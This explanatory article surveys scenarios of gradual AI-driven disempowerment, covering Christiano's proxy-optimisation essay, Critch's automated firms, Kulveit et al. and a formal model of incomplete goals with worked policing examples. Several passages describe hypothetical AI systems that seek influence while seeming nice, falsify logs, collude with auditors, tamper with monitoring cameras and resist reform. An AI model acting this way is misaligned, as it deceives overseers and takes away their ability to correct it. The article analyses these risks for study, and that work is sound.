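# Scenarios in which AI slowly erodes human welfare

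## What a slow decline caused by AI would mean

Writers who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could ruin humanity have mostly described a sudden event, in which a powerful system outwits the people who built it and takes control. Since about 2019, several researchers have described a slower decline, in which companies, governments and households hand more and more work and judgement to AI systems. In these accounts, people's lives gradually get worse or their influence shrinks, and eventually they can no longer undo the change. The scenarios differ widely in how this happens and how bad the outcome is.

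Suppose a city judges its police by the number of crimes that residents report, and the force uses AI systems to reduce that number. The systems try thousands of small changes and keep those that lower it. Some of these changes prevent crimes, but others only discourage reporting, for example by adding a page to the online form or routing callers to a chatbot that talks them out of filing. Reported crime falls every quarter and reaches a record low. But burglars notice that fewer cases reach a detective, so they break into more homes, and the city becomes less safe than before.

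The example builds on a list in *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The list contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, raising reported life satisfaction with helping someone live a good life, and increasing wealth on paper with gaining real control over resources. People can measure reports, survey answers and account balances quickly. The things they care about are much harder to measure, and Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap.

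In a *sudden takeover*, AI systems quickly seize control from people by force or deception. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which gets rid of humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable material. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls such scenarios "decisive" and quotes another philosopher, Toby Ord, for whom a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". In the police story, by contrast, no AI system seeks power, and there is no single day on which things go wrong. *Gradual disempowerment*, by 80,000 Hours, points out that people could lose power and even die out after engineers had kept AI systems from scheming against them.

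### Terms

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone pursues instead of what people actually want. The police above, for example, pursue fewer reports instead of fewer crimes. Most proxies track the real goal for a while. *Proxy failure*, which many writers call Goodhart's law, begins when further gains on the proxy set back the real goal, as when the longer form starts to protect burglars.

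*Intent alignment* means that an AI system is trying to do what its user or operator wants. A travel assistant is intent-aligned if it looks for the cheapest flight because you asked for that, even if it sometimes misses one, but not if it steers you to an airline in pursuit of some other goal. The definition doesn't cover the interests of anyone besides the user or operator. For example, if a police chief wants a lower reported crime figure and the system delivers one without reducing crime, the system is intent-aligned but residents still lose out.

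Christiano presented his scenario as the result of failing to solve intent alignment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent a slow decline. The paper also calls economies and states "aligned" when they broadly provide what people want.

A *multipolar* situation involves many competing AI systems, firms or states, with none in overall control. An example is a market in which twenty shipping companies each run their own AI negotiator. A world in which one government's AI outclasses every rival is *unipolar*. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses the term "multipolar", and the AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Multipolar Scenarios* defines such a scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, which still allows many bad outcomes.

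Kasirzadeh, following Ord, defines an *existential catastrophe* as human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential to thrive. An asteroid that killed everyone would qualify, as would a world where billions of people had permanently lost any means of changing how machines ran their affairs. A war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would not qualify.

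### Welfare, influence and survival

"Decline" can mean three different losses, and authors often shift between them. People's *welfare* falls when their health, security, relationships or knowledge get worse. They lose *influence* when they can no longer steer the economy, the state or their culture, whether by voting, buying, striking or simply doing the work. They go *extinct* only when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, which is the strict definition that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses.

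The wording of Christiano's essay has caused confusion about how these scenarios end. In the comments under the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that it led readers to think no robot army ever seizes the world. He cited a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, who had read the slow half of the essay as a story in which humans become irrelevant but don't go extinct. Christiano replied that Matthews had described the slow half more accurately than the fast half. But he conceded that there had been a miscommunication about the end state, because by "influence" he had meant, among other things, control of the military.

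People can lose influence and stay comfortable, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. Workers' share of national income falls towards zero and people live well on investments or state payments, while AI systems control more of the resources and make more of the decisions. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, likens the result to a human zoo, where people may still hold elections but governments can't really change the system. In the harsher case, *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that still looks rich. Whether the comfortable version counts as a catastrophe depends partly on values. Kulveit and colleagues think it does, because humanity would lose the ability to direct resources to the ends it chooses. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that it can, provided the loss is permanent and large enough to curtail humanity's future,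 and they admit that someone has to judge which forms of influence matter.

An analyst who leaves this possibility out will misjudge the total danger. Sienicki and Sienicki write *C* for a civilisation-wide catastrophe that AI brings about, and *E* for any of three permanent endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilisation beyond repair, or permanent disempowerment. Then

P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* and not *C*).

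Anyone who looks only for disasters is estimating P(*E* and *C*). If humanity drifts into permanent powerlessness while remaining materially well off, that outcome falls under P(*E* and not *C*), and leaving out that term means assuming it is zero. Neither term includes ordinary losses of welfare. A population could grow lonelier, sicker and worse informed for decades without reaching any of the three endpoints, so evidence that an AI product harms its users is not yet evidence for an existential catastrophe.

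Welfare can also fall while people keep their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) points out that governments and ideologies have already produced outcomes that almost everyone now finds abhorrent, including seizures of property and genocide. But those societies still depended on human labour and obedience, so people kept some influence over them, and a system that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. The burgled city is a milder case, since residents who learn what lies behind the statistics can vote out the mayor.

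People can also have little influence for a time without losing it for good, since they constantly delegate decisions and take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish between how much say people have at a given moment, which they place on a notional scale from 0 to 1, and the probability that people avoid losing that say permanently. A society could be near 0 on the scale and still be likely to recover.

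Extinction could happen without an earlier decline in either welfare or influence. A sudden takeover could kill people who were healthy, rich and in charge a week earlier. Andrew Critch's 2021 *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a scenario in which companies no longer need people. Material welfare rises at first because automated firms sell people many goods at very low prices, but people lose control during this time. They die out only later, as the firms use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

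A decline can also stop well short of extinction. People live all over the world, depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and could in some places adapt after their institutions fell. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that a prediction of extinction must name a further mechanism that reaches all the survivors. One candidate comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who suggest that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities became unaffordable. This would cause extinction only if it happened everywhere and without relief, which is a much stronger claim than that prices would rise.

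### What "gradual" can mean

A "gradual" decline can mean one that happens in small steps, one that takes a long time, or one with no single moment that could be called the failure. A scenario may be gradual in one of these ways and abrupt in another.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a decline that happens in small steps and requires no acute jump in what AI systems can do. Kasirzadeh also describes small steps, and compares the build-up of AI harms to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible. Her scenario nonetheless ends abruptly. Smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse that historians could date.

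A decline made up of small steps may also be over quickly. Christiano wrote in the comments under his essay that the slow phase "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker. He said that if humanity's successors had built a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures the energy of a whole star) by 2050, it was not clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He suggested that roughly a year might pass between the loss of control and a robot takeover. Critch tells both slow and fast versions of his story and asks readers not to dwell on the speed. Kasirzadeh sets her scenario in 2040, after about a decade of hurried deployment, but she calls the time axis of her diagram purely illustrative. A "slow" decline in this literature may therefore take a few decades or much less.

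Other papers stress that the process has no identifiable moment of failure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, distinguishes gradual loss of control from other risks because no single agent causes it through a single defining event. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a related worry that control of armed forces might shrink so subtly that nobody notices before human authority has gone. For example, a commander who approves every recommendation from a targeting system could lose actual control while keeping her formal authority, without any particular approval marking the loss.

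Whether anyone could intervene depends partly on how long the decline takes and whether it includes visible crises. In a long decline without crises, people may have decades to act but never feel any urgency. If the decline happens through many small steps within two years, they might have too little time to act and no crisis to alarm them.

### The main accounts

Five publications set out most of the ideas:

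- March 2019: Christiano's scenario of optimising what can be measured, in which institutions grow ever better at hitting proxies until the proxies come apart from what people intended.
- March 2021: Critch's scenario of companies that no longer need people, in which competition among automated firms pushes humans out of control and then out of existence.
- 2024: Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights weaken society until a shock brings it down.
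- October 2024: dehumanisation by industrial systems, which Critch (2024), in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, links to *successionism*, the acceptance of machines replacing humanity.
- January 2025: the argument for gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues, who think that institutions serve people largely because they need them, and that AI could end the need; the conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed in July.

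### Two questions for every case

Each of these scenarios depends on several steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence or argument for every one. In the police example, we would need to know whether the AI systems suppress reports, whether suppressed reports lead to more burglaries, whether the same happens in other cities, and why nobody could reverse it afterwards. Good evidence that reports fall would establish only the first step, and permanence is usually the hardest to establish.

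People might stop a slow decline through *corrective feedback*, which means pushing back against a harm as it grows, for example through protest, regulation or court rulings. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only the feedback that makes matters worse, and so portray a society that slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. That is too strong a description of the 2025 paper. Kulveit et al. do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer "not necessarily", because companies that profit from replacing workers could spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. Much of the disagreement is about whether people would probably fail to stop the decline or only might.

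Whether people resist a slow decline may well depend on what they are losing. If someone takes their possessions, they notice and have someone to blame. Far fewer people would have reason to protest if they lost influence during an economic boom, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that growth and apparent prosperity could mask the shift in power.

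## Christiano's 2019 scenario of optimising what can be measured

Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a slow decline in which institutions pursue proxies for their goals, and Part II describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves until there is a breakdown. In both, he assumed that companies and governments would use AI widely before anything went badly wrong, so problems would build up across the whole economy.

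### Persuading Bob and helping Bob

Suppose you want Bob to vote for Alice. You can try different pitches and keep the ones that work, or you can build a model of his behaviour and search it for whatever would win his vote. Both methods work because the result is easy to measure and arrives soon. Now suppose you want to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, which depends on whether her winning would help create the kind of society he wants. You can't judge whether you succeeded from how he votes. The consequences may take decades to appear, and by then they will be mixed with the effects of many other causes.

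Christiano argued that you can't help Bob by trial and error. You have to understand what you are doing and why it should turn out well. Data still help, but you need some understanding even to know what to learn from them.

His other pairs of goals differ in the same way. For example, it's easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, to increase someone's wealth on paper than their control over resources, and to reduce their feeling of uncertainty than to increase their knowledge.

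Christiano expected machine learning to increase the advantage of the measurable goal in each pair because of how it works. In a comment, he wrote that most of it amounts to "try a bunch of things and do more of what works", or to predicting which of many options will work and choosing it. A campaign office might test twelve leaflets, but a learning system could test millions of messages and tailor each to a single voter. It would not give comparable help to a volunteer who sits down with Bob to think through the election.

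*Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* interprets this argument as relying mainly on political and economic competition. According to a reply quoted alongside this interpretation, competition need not become any stronger, because if measurable goals become easier to achieve, organisations that pursue them will outcompete the rest anyway.

### How the proxies come apart

People currently steer the future partly by talking about what they want and acting on it. Christiano expected this kind of reasoning to lose influence to methods machines refined by trial and error. People would try to use those methods by giving the machines proxies for what they cared about, and for a while this would work well.

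A company that pursues profit, for example, mostly has to make things people want to buy. Once its AI systems become good enough at finding other sources of profit, it can earn more by manipulating customers and capturing its regulators, and eventually by extortion and theft. Its shareholders may want to use their gains to improve the world, but their advisers find it easier to convince them that they have done so than to help them do it. The police in this scenario keep complaints down by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. Legislators pass laws that seem to address problems, while voters become less able to see what the problems are.

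People would notice some of this and push back, and they could improve a proxy or ban a particular trick. The city in the police example could survey households about burglary instead of counting reports. Christiano thought such repairs would work at first, but that the world would become too complicated for people to design them unaided. They would then use machine learning to design the repairs, which would also require a measurable target. An AI system that checks the police figures, for instance, might learn to produce reassuring audits. Eventually, any large reform would threaten the scores of millions of systems, which would oppose it.

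Christiano expected many people to sense that something had gone wrong, and thought populist movements might demand reform without knowing what to change. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Educated people would disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong, since incomes would be rising and the harm would look much like ordinary lobbying or corruption.

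Christiano offered no proof that proxies must fail when optimised hard enough, though a later mathematical model covers one version of the claim. In the comments under Christiano's essay, Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, suggested that proxies might not fail. If human values are a complicated combination of easily measured goals and detailed models of the world, a rich enough set of proxies might capture what people care about. He added that he didn't know whether this was so, and that the match between proxies and values might break down later as AI systems grew.

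### How Part II differs

Part II adds AI systems that seek influence. Training searches through a vast number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system would also score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. Testing whether a system seems nice doesn't help much, since an influence-seeking system has good reason to seem nice. Christiano imagined such systems behaving usefully until a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster let failures spread from one automated system to the next. Afterwards, people would be left with powerful systems they couldn't remove.

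In Part I, the systems pursue the targets that people set, and the harm comes from those targets. In Part II, they pursue other goals and meet the targets only while doing so serves those goals. Christiano acknowledged that the distinction is not sharp. If an automated company runs off with its investors' money, it may be following a very bad measure of success, or it may no longer be pursuing that measure.

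Neither part is meant to cover every danger from AI. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, listed several others in the comments, including AI-powered propaganda that drives everyone "effectively insane". Christiano classed that as a different problem from intent alignment. Dai replied that it looked like an extreme case of Part I, because persuasion is easy to measure, unlike helping people find the truth. Dai seems right, since Christiano's opening example is a campaign to win Bob's vote.

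### Is this anything new?

In a comment on Christiano's essay, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Part I was a forecast or a description of current events. He thought civilisation had little ability left to get anything it couldn't measure within a short time, and that machine learning had made an old problem much worse. The researcher Tobias Baumann also thought the problem was old, but he was more hopeful. He argued that organisations have always favoured measurable goals and have usually kept the damage within limits, and that a truly general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure.

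Christiano conceded most of Baumann's point, agreeing that AI in general needn't be better at easily measured goals than at others. He was predicting what would probably go wrong with machine learning as engineers practise it, so his forecast depends on how they train future systems.

A critic on the forum LessWrong made a fuller case for doubt at the end of the 2010s, starting with a story about the mathematician George Dantzig. In the late 1940s, Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to solve optimisation problems whose goals and limits are all linear. He later used it to plan his diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and chose a common-sense diet. The critic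 concluded that people tend to try a new method on everything, notice where it fails and stop using it there, usually without doing much harm.

But Dantzig could check the diet his program recommended before following it. One reply pointed out that people could ignore early algorithms' recommendations, whereas a system that acts on its own can do damage before anyone looks, and its mistakes may be far subtler than recommending gallons of vinegar. Another reply was that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, a situation with little historical precedent.

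The critic also asked why the effects weren't already visible, given how widely companies were using machine learning. Defenders pointed to biased algorithms, since nobody can directly measure whether an algorithm is fair, and to social media feeds that maximise clicks. Evidence from feeds and chatbots has accumulated since then, so the facts behind this objection have changed.

Finally, the critic asked why the scenario singled out measurability. Deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most recent AI, was also poor at understanding causes and needed enormous labelled datasets, and one could invent a disaster scenario from either weakness. A defender replied that those weaknesses would probably fade as the technology improved, while learning to do what people mean, rather than what they measure, seemed most likely to remain a problem. That is a reasonable guess, but the scenario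 then depends on a forecast about which weaknesses will last.

### Would people use AI to repair the damage?

Carl Shulman, who had complained that Christiano's wording hid the robot armies, also doubted that the halfway state could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as feeds that manipulate users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse such harms, he thought the decline would continue until they had lost nearly all control. He could imagine one lasting mixture, in which AI systems had seized some countries, such as the United States and China, while others, such as Japan, kept their AI systems and robot armies under human control.

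The commenter SoerenMind replied that fairly well-aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to work on alignment, so people would need to check their proposals. But if people could check such difficult work, SoerenMind argued, supervising AI would have been relatively easy from the start, and Part I would be less worrying. SoerenMind saw a more hopeful route, in which each generation of AI helps people align a slightly smarter one, but called this a big assumption.

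Who is right depends on whether people can tell good alignment research from bad. Shulman's argument is strong if a faulty method fails visibly within a few months, but much weaker if the method looks fine for ten years, because the research would then have the same problem as helping Bob.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, "somewhat" expected people to solve Part I by default. To him, the scenario seemed to depend on human reasoning staying as powerful as it is today, even though people could use AI to improve it. They may well do so, but an AI tutor could also be biased towards what can be measured. A company can easily measure whether a student feels well informed after a lesson, but will struggle to measure whether the student is well informed.

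Another commenter, Donald Hobson, thought trial and error would also protect people. If an AI system made crime report forms longer, people would quickly realise what it was doing. They would have to patch the system many times before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and public anger after each failure would slow its adoption. He expected the resulting systems to be no worse aligned than modern capitalism.

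### The 2021 story

In 2021, Christiano published a longer story in which people do make the repairs Hobson described, and make them well. He assumed that alignment was harder than he expected, that society handled AI more competently, and that things still turned out worse. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

In the story, AI systems run factories and shipping, and soon they design the factories, finance them and audit the accounts. People can no longer tell a good design from a bad one, so they judge by results. Amazon pays its shareholders, cities survive in war games and bank balances rise. Some of the results then turn out to be fake:

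- An AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme.
- A factory and its auditors collude to report an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it.
- Drones in a war game let the enemy take a city, because the enemy has tampered with communications to make everything look fine.

In the scenario, people respond sensibly by penalising advisers for profits that later prove fraudulent, auditing the auditors, and installing so many cameras that tampering with one achieves nothing. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually discover and dislike. For a while this is almost as good as behaving well, and people are healthier and happier in every way they can measure.

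But the penalties apply only to failures that people discover. The sensors and the systems that monitor them become too complicated for anyone to understand, and people grow numb to warnings because some AI watchdog can always produce a frightening story. Eventually the AI systems defeat all the safeguards together. They take over the cameras, replace the data with permanent good news and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano thought they would most likely kill people incidentally, or else keep them alive and happy but powerless, with a negligible share of resources.

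The story gives Part I a violent ending without the influence-seeking systems of Part II, since every machine in it pursues only results that people will judge to be good. It also answers Hobson, because each repair gives the systems another incentive to hide their failures better. Christiano stressed in the comments that each machine was itself misaligned and that the disaster didn't arise merely from how the machines interacted, which distinguishes his story from Critch's production web.

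Readers asked why nobody in the scenario escapes in time. One asked why a security AI wouldn't earn a reward by exposing the plot. Christiano answered that if people could understand the danger, they would already have trained systems to explain it to them. The scenario requires a plan that looks harmless even after someone has pointed out every catch, which he called one of the main ways it was more pessimistic than his usual view. Another reader expected engineers to keep receiving reports on how each machine performed. Christiano said that this kind of understanding scared him, because efforts to reduce near misses might turn them into full catastrophes.

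Dai raised essentially the same objection as Shulman, asking why safety researchers in the story don't use AI to improve alignment. Christiano replied that they do, but that it may not change the outcome. Nothing in the story shows that their efforts would fail. Christiano thought it more likely that people would have time to solve alignment with AI's help or to reach some new political settlement. He also said that an international agreement to pause development was feasible and might be the easiest way out.

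Christiano focused on a gap of about three years between a "kind-of-weird" world and one that machines were transforming beyond recognition, though his own guess was anywhere from 3 to 30 years. He wrote that a slower version would be much less frightening because people would have more time to solve the problems.

### What would make the loss permanent?

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, identified five reasons why a society that had followed bad proxies might never recover.

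Competition is the first reason flawed systems might stay in use. A police chief may know that a predictive system is unfair and still keep it, because dropping it would worsen the crime figures and damage the chief's career. People who profit from the systems would also lobby to keep them, much as Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019. Finally, people would sincerely disagree about whether anything was wrong. Defenders could cite excellent statistics, while critics might have only a vague sense that life was worse than it could be.

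These pressures would delay a repair, and dependence on AI could make the delay much longer. Clarke compares this dependence to our reliance on electricity, which people probably wouldn't give up even if research showed that it would make the future worse. If AI systems had replaced most doctors and lawyers, universities would have closed the schools that trained human ones. The AI systems might also resist a repair because it would lower their scores. Narrow systems might only offer better protection to residents who didn't file complaints. More general ones could divide a reform movement or cut the funding for research into better goals.

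Shah thought that dependence and resistance explained most of the risk. He also questioned the policing example, because it wasn't obvious to him that people would prefer biased officers to a biased algorithm that led to less crime at lower cost. Clarke accepted this but worried that even a sensible choice could entrench such algorithms, which would matter more once AI systems were more powerful.

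Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769, the Māori were the only people there. They sold land to the British for guns, metal tools and other goods. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Early contact was mostly peaceful and made the Māori richer. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848, the British bought over 30% of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought the Māori. By 1872, they had substantial control over the country's future.

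This shows how a people can lose control through steps that looked reasonable to those who took them. But the British wanted the land, which makes them more like the influence-seeking systems of Part II than the police computer in Part I. Clarke's other precedents include the spread of farming, which may have worsened health for thousands of years. Farming communities outnumbered and displaced hunter-gatherers, and after a few generations the farmers couldn't easily go back, even though nobody had plotted against them. But farmers still ran their own societies, so the case is better evidence for lasting harm than for lasting loss of control.

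In a real version of the police example, people eventually found out that the figures had been manipulated, which gives some reason for hope. US police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and officers' activity, and its figures affect promotion and pay. Clarke reports that in one year New York's recorded crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that it had fallen only about 40%. These percentages come from a podcast, so they are weak evidence about the exact size of the gap. Clarke fears that AI systems would be harder to inspect. Shah replied that people can inspect a machine learning system more easily than a human brain, so replacing officers one by one needn't make a police force more opaque. He granted that replacing the whole force with a single system probably would.

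Clarke was also unsure how bad a permanent version of Part I would be, and listed possibilities ranging from slow extinction to a world much better than ours. Christiano seemed to have in mind a world better than today's in which people could use only a small part of the universe's resources. A defender of the scenario on LessWrong described something similar, with people leading great lives but losing more than 99% of the future's potential value. When this defender raised the idea among about six people interested in AI safety, the others all found Part I convincing but pictured daily life as worse than it is now. Even the scenario's supporters disagreed about whether people would lose welfare or only influence.

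A later critic argued that none of Clarke's five reasons could lead to a permanent catastrophe from misaligned AI unless the AI systems sought power. For example, the critic saw no obvious reason why honest disagreement would be worse in several hundred years than today if no AI system was working to prolong it. Christiano accepted the main conclusion. In a clarification that a reader posted under the 2019 essay, he described catastrophic versions of Part I as a form of misaligned power-seeking, which he considered "the main way the problem is locked in".

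Some forum members still defend a version without power-seeking. They point out that training AI on human ratings already rewards it for deceiving its raters, and that companies will let AI run large parts of the world simply because it is profitable. This explains how a decline could start, but not why people could never reverse it.

### How Christiano's view developed

Christiano had already qualified Part I in the 2019 comments. He called it misleading in one sense, because the slow phase might be brief, and said the most misleading part was its closing sentence, which describes a future in which humanity has spread through the stars. He had concentrated on the slow phase because he thought it contained the last chance to act. He also worried that talk of killer robots made the problem look too easy. He thought people could probably build systems that avoided killing anyone and still fail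 to give those systems good goals.

Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he didn't consider this scenario the most likely future. If they failed, he expected that they would typically still avoid the most blatant disasters for a long time. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, after allowing for the chance that alignment succeeds. He said he would expect the loss to be close to 100% if he knew that people would fail as badly as possible.

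Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, kept much of Part I but gave it a different ending. The talk describes what he then saw as the most likely route to catastrophe. AI systems run warehouses, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and people understand so little of this that they train the systems on results. A system might start by flattering the people who judge it and later falsify the logs that record its errors. If people punish the failures they catch, the system may learn to behave well or to misbehave only in ways they can't catch, and he didn't know which was more likely.

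One misbehaving system wouldn't be a disaster, since others would stop it or alert people. But many systems could share the same flaw. Each would have reason to behave while it expected the others to side with humans, and to revolt once it expected them to revolt. A war might tip them from cooperation into revolt. Christiano put the plausibility of these outcomes at "tens of percent" and thought that if the problem was real, experiments would probably give clear evidence of it in advance.

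Since 2019, Christiano has mostly changed his view of how the scenario ends. He still thought that people would train AI on results they could measure and gradually stop understanding what it did, but by 2023 he presented this as the background to a takeover. His estimates leave some room for other endings. According to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete at 46%. Takeover and a further 9% for extinction by other means account for 31 percentage points of that 46%, so a permanent decline in which people survived and no AI system took control would have to fall within the remaining 15.

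## A mathematical model of incomplete goals

Christiano argued informally that goals that leave out part of what people want will eventually do harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this claim for a very simple world with one AI system acting for one person. It identifies conditions under which an AI that pursues any incomplete goal for long enough will make the person much worse off.

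### The model

A state of the world, *s*, is a list of *L* numbers, one for each thing the person values, such as health or free time. The paper calls these things *attributes*. The person's utility, *U*(*s*), measures how good the state is for them and rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute *i* has a minimum value, *bᵢ*.

The model represents limited resources with a cost function, *C*(*s*), that rises with every attribute. A state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. Once the AI has used up all the resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

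The person can't write down everything they value, so they give the AI a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes. The AI then changes the world little by little until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about how it gets there, so their main results don't depend on which algorithm the AI uses.

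The paper's own example is a content recommendation feed. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers tell the system to raise only revenue and quality, because community well-being is so hard to measure. In a simulation, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly, and the same happened with every other pair of attributes. If no attribute can go below zero, the best feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only the sum of revenue and quality ends with about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

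### Why unmentioned attributes fall

The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy doesn't mention is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy does mention. That would increase the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final. The AI lowers the unmentioned attributes because they use resources without adding to its score, so it needs no hostility towards them.

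This doesn't prove that the person is worse off, because the gains might outweigh the losses. The main theorem gives the conditions under which they can't. Suppose that for every number *u*, the set of states

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

is compact, which for lists of numbers means closed and bounded. Roughly, if you move far enough in any direction, you either run out of resources or end up with utility below *u*. Then for every *u*, every proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute *k*, there is some level *B* such that if the floor *bₖ* is below *B*, maximising the proxy eventually brings utility down to *u* or lower. The converse also holds: if the guarantee holds for every such proxy, the sets must be compact.

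You can choose *u* as low as you like, so the result can be arbitrarily bad if the floor is low enough.

Diminishing returns are the most familiar reason the condition might hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as (∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*), which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The sets are compact if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to cost, its sensitivity shrinks towards zero as it grows, and the cost of a further unit never falls below some positive amount. The AI then keeps increasing some attributes as the utility gained from each increase shrinks, using resources taken from attributes that matter more and more.

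### A worked example

In a hypothetical city with ten police officers, *x* officers answer emergency calls and *y* investigate burglaries, so *x* + *y* can't exceed 10. The city's true utility is ln *x* + ln *y*. The city tells an AI scheduler to raise *x* because response times are easy to measure.

| Stage | *x* | *y* | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with six officers unassigned | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
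| The AI assigns all six to emergency calls | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| The AI moves nearly all the investigators too | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| The best possible division | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |

If the mayor reviewed the scheduler after its first change, she would find that the target had gone up and that the city was better off. But this gain came from using idle officers, and none were left, so the scheduler could then raise *x* only by reassigning investigators. By the third row, only one officer works on burglaries, for half a day a week, and the city is worse off than before it bought the system. If the scheduler goes on to (9.99, 0.01), utility drops to −2.30.

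Early gains therefore don't show that a goal is safe. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a past correlation between a proxy and the real goal is limited evidence about what will happen once someone starts maximising the proxy. They recommend testing a proxy under the same pressure it will face in use.

Strictly speaking, the paper requires a utility function that also covers negative amounts, which logarithms don't, but the same reasoning applies.

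### When a proxy is harmless or useful

The outcome in this example depends heavily on the low floor. If a staffing rule kept at least one officer on burglaries, the scheduler would stop at (9, 1), where utility is 2.20. That is lower than the utility at (8, 2) but higher than the 1.39 the city started with. The scheduler leaves the city worse off than at the start only if the floor is below about 0.42 of an officer.

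In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth raises two objections to the compactness condition. First, he argues that it is too weak to explain actual failures, because the theorem shows that maximising a proxy would be bad if some floor were low enough, but real floors may be higher. Second, he finds it too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Proxies can clearly fail even when such a limit exists.

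He proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every best possible state, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. An AI that maximises the proxy will then miss the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state in which it sits at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy will then end in a worse state than doing nothing.

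With the staffing rule, the police example meets only Minimal Balance. The best division is still five and five, but (9, 1) is better than the starting point. With a floor of 0.1, the example also meets Actual Balance, because no state with a tenth of an investigator scores above −0.01. Each condition is sufficient for its result, but neither is necessary. The conditions also require less of the utility function, and for Actual Balance people only need to be able to rank states from better to worse.

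A proxy can be harmless if what it omits should get no resources anyway. In one of Neth's examples, *x* and *y* can add up to at most 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. A unit of *y* uses as much of that total as a unit of *x* and always adds twice as much true utility, so the proxy and true utility are highest at the same point.

In other cases, a proxy is useful but not ideal, and Neth measures this with two kinds of loss. The *ideal loss* is the utility of the best possible state minus the utility of the state that maximises the proxy. The *actual loss* is today's utility minus the utility of that same proxy-maximising state. With the staffing rule, the ideal loss is about 1.02 and the actual loss is about −0.81, so using the scheduler is better than doing nothing. If discovering and pursuing its true goal would lower utility by less than 1.02, the city should do that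 instead.

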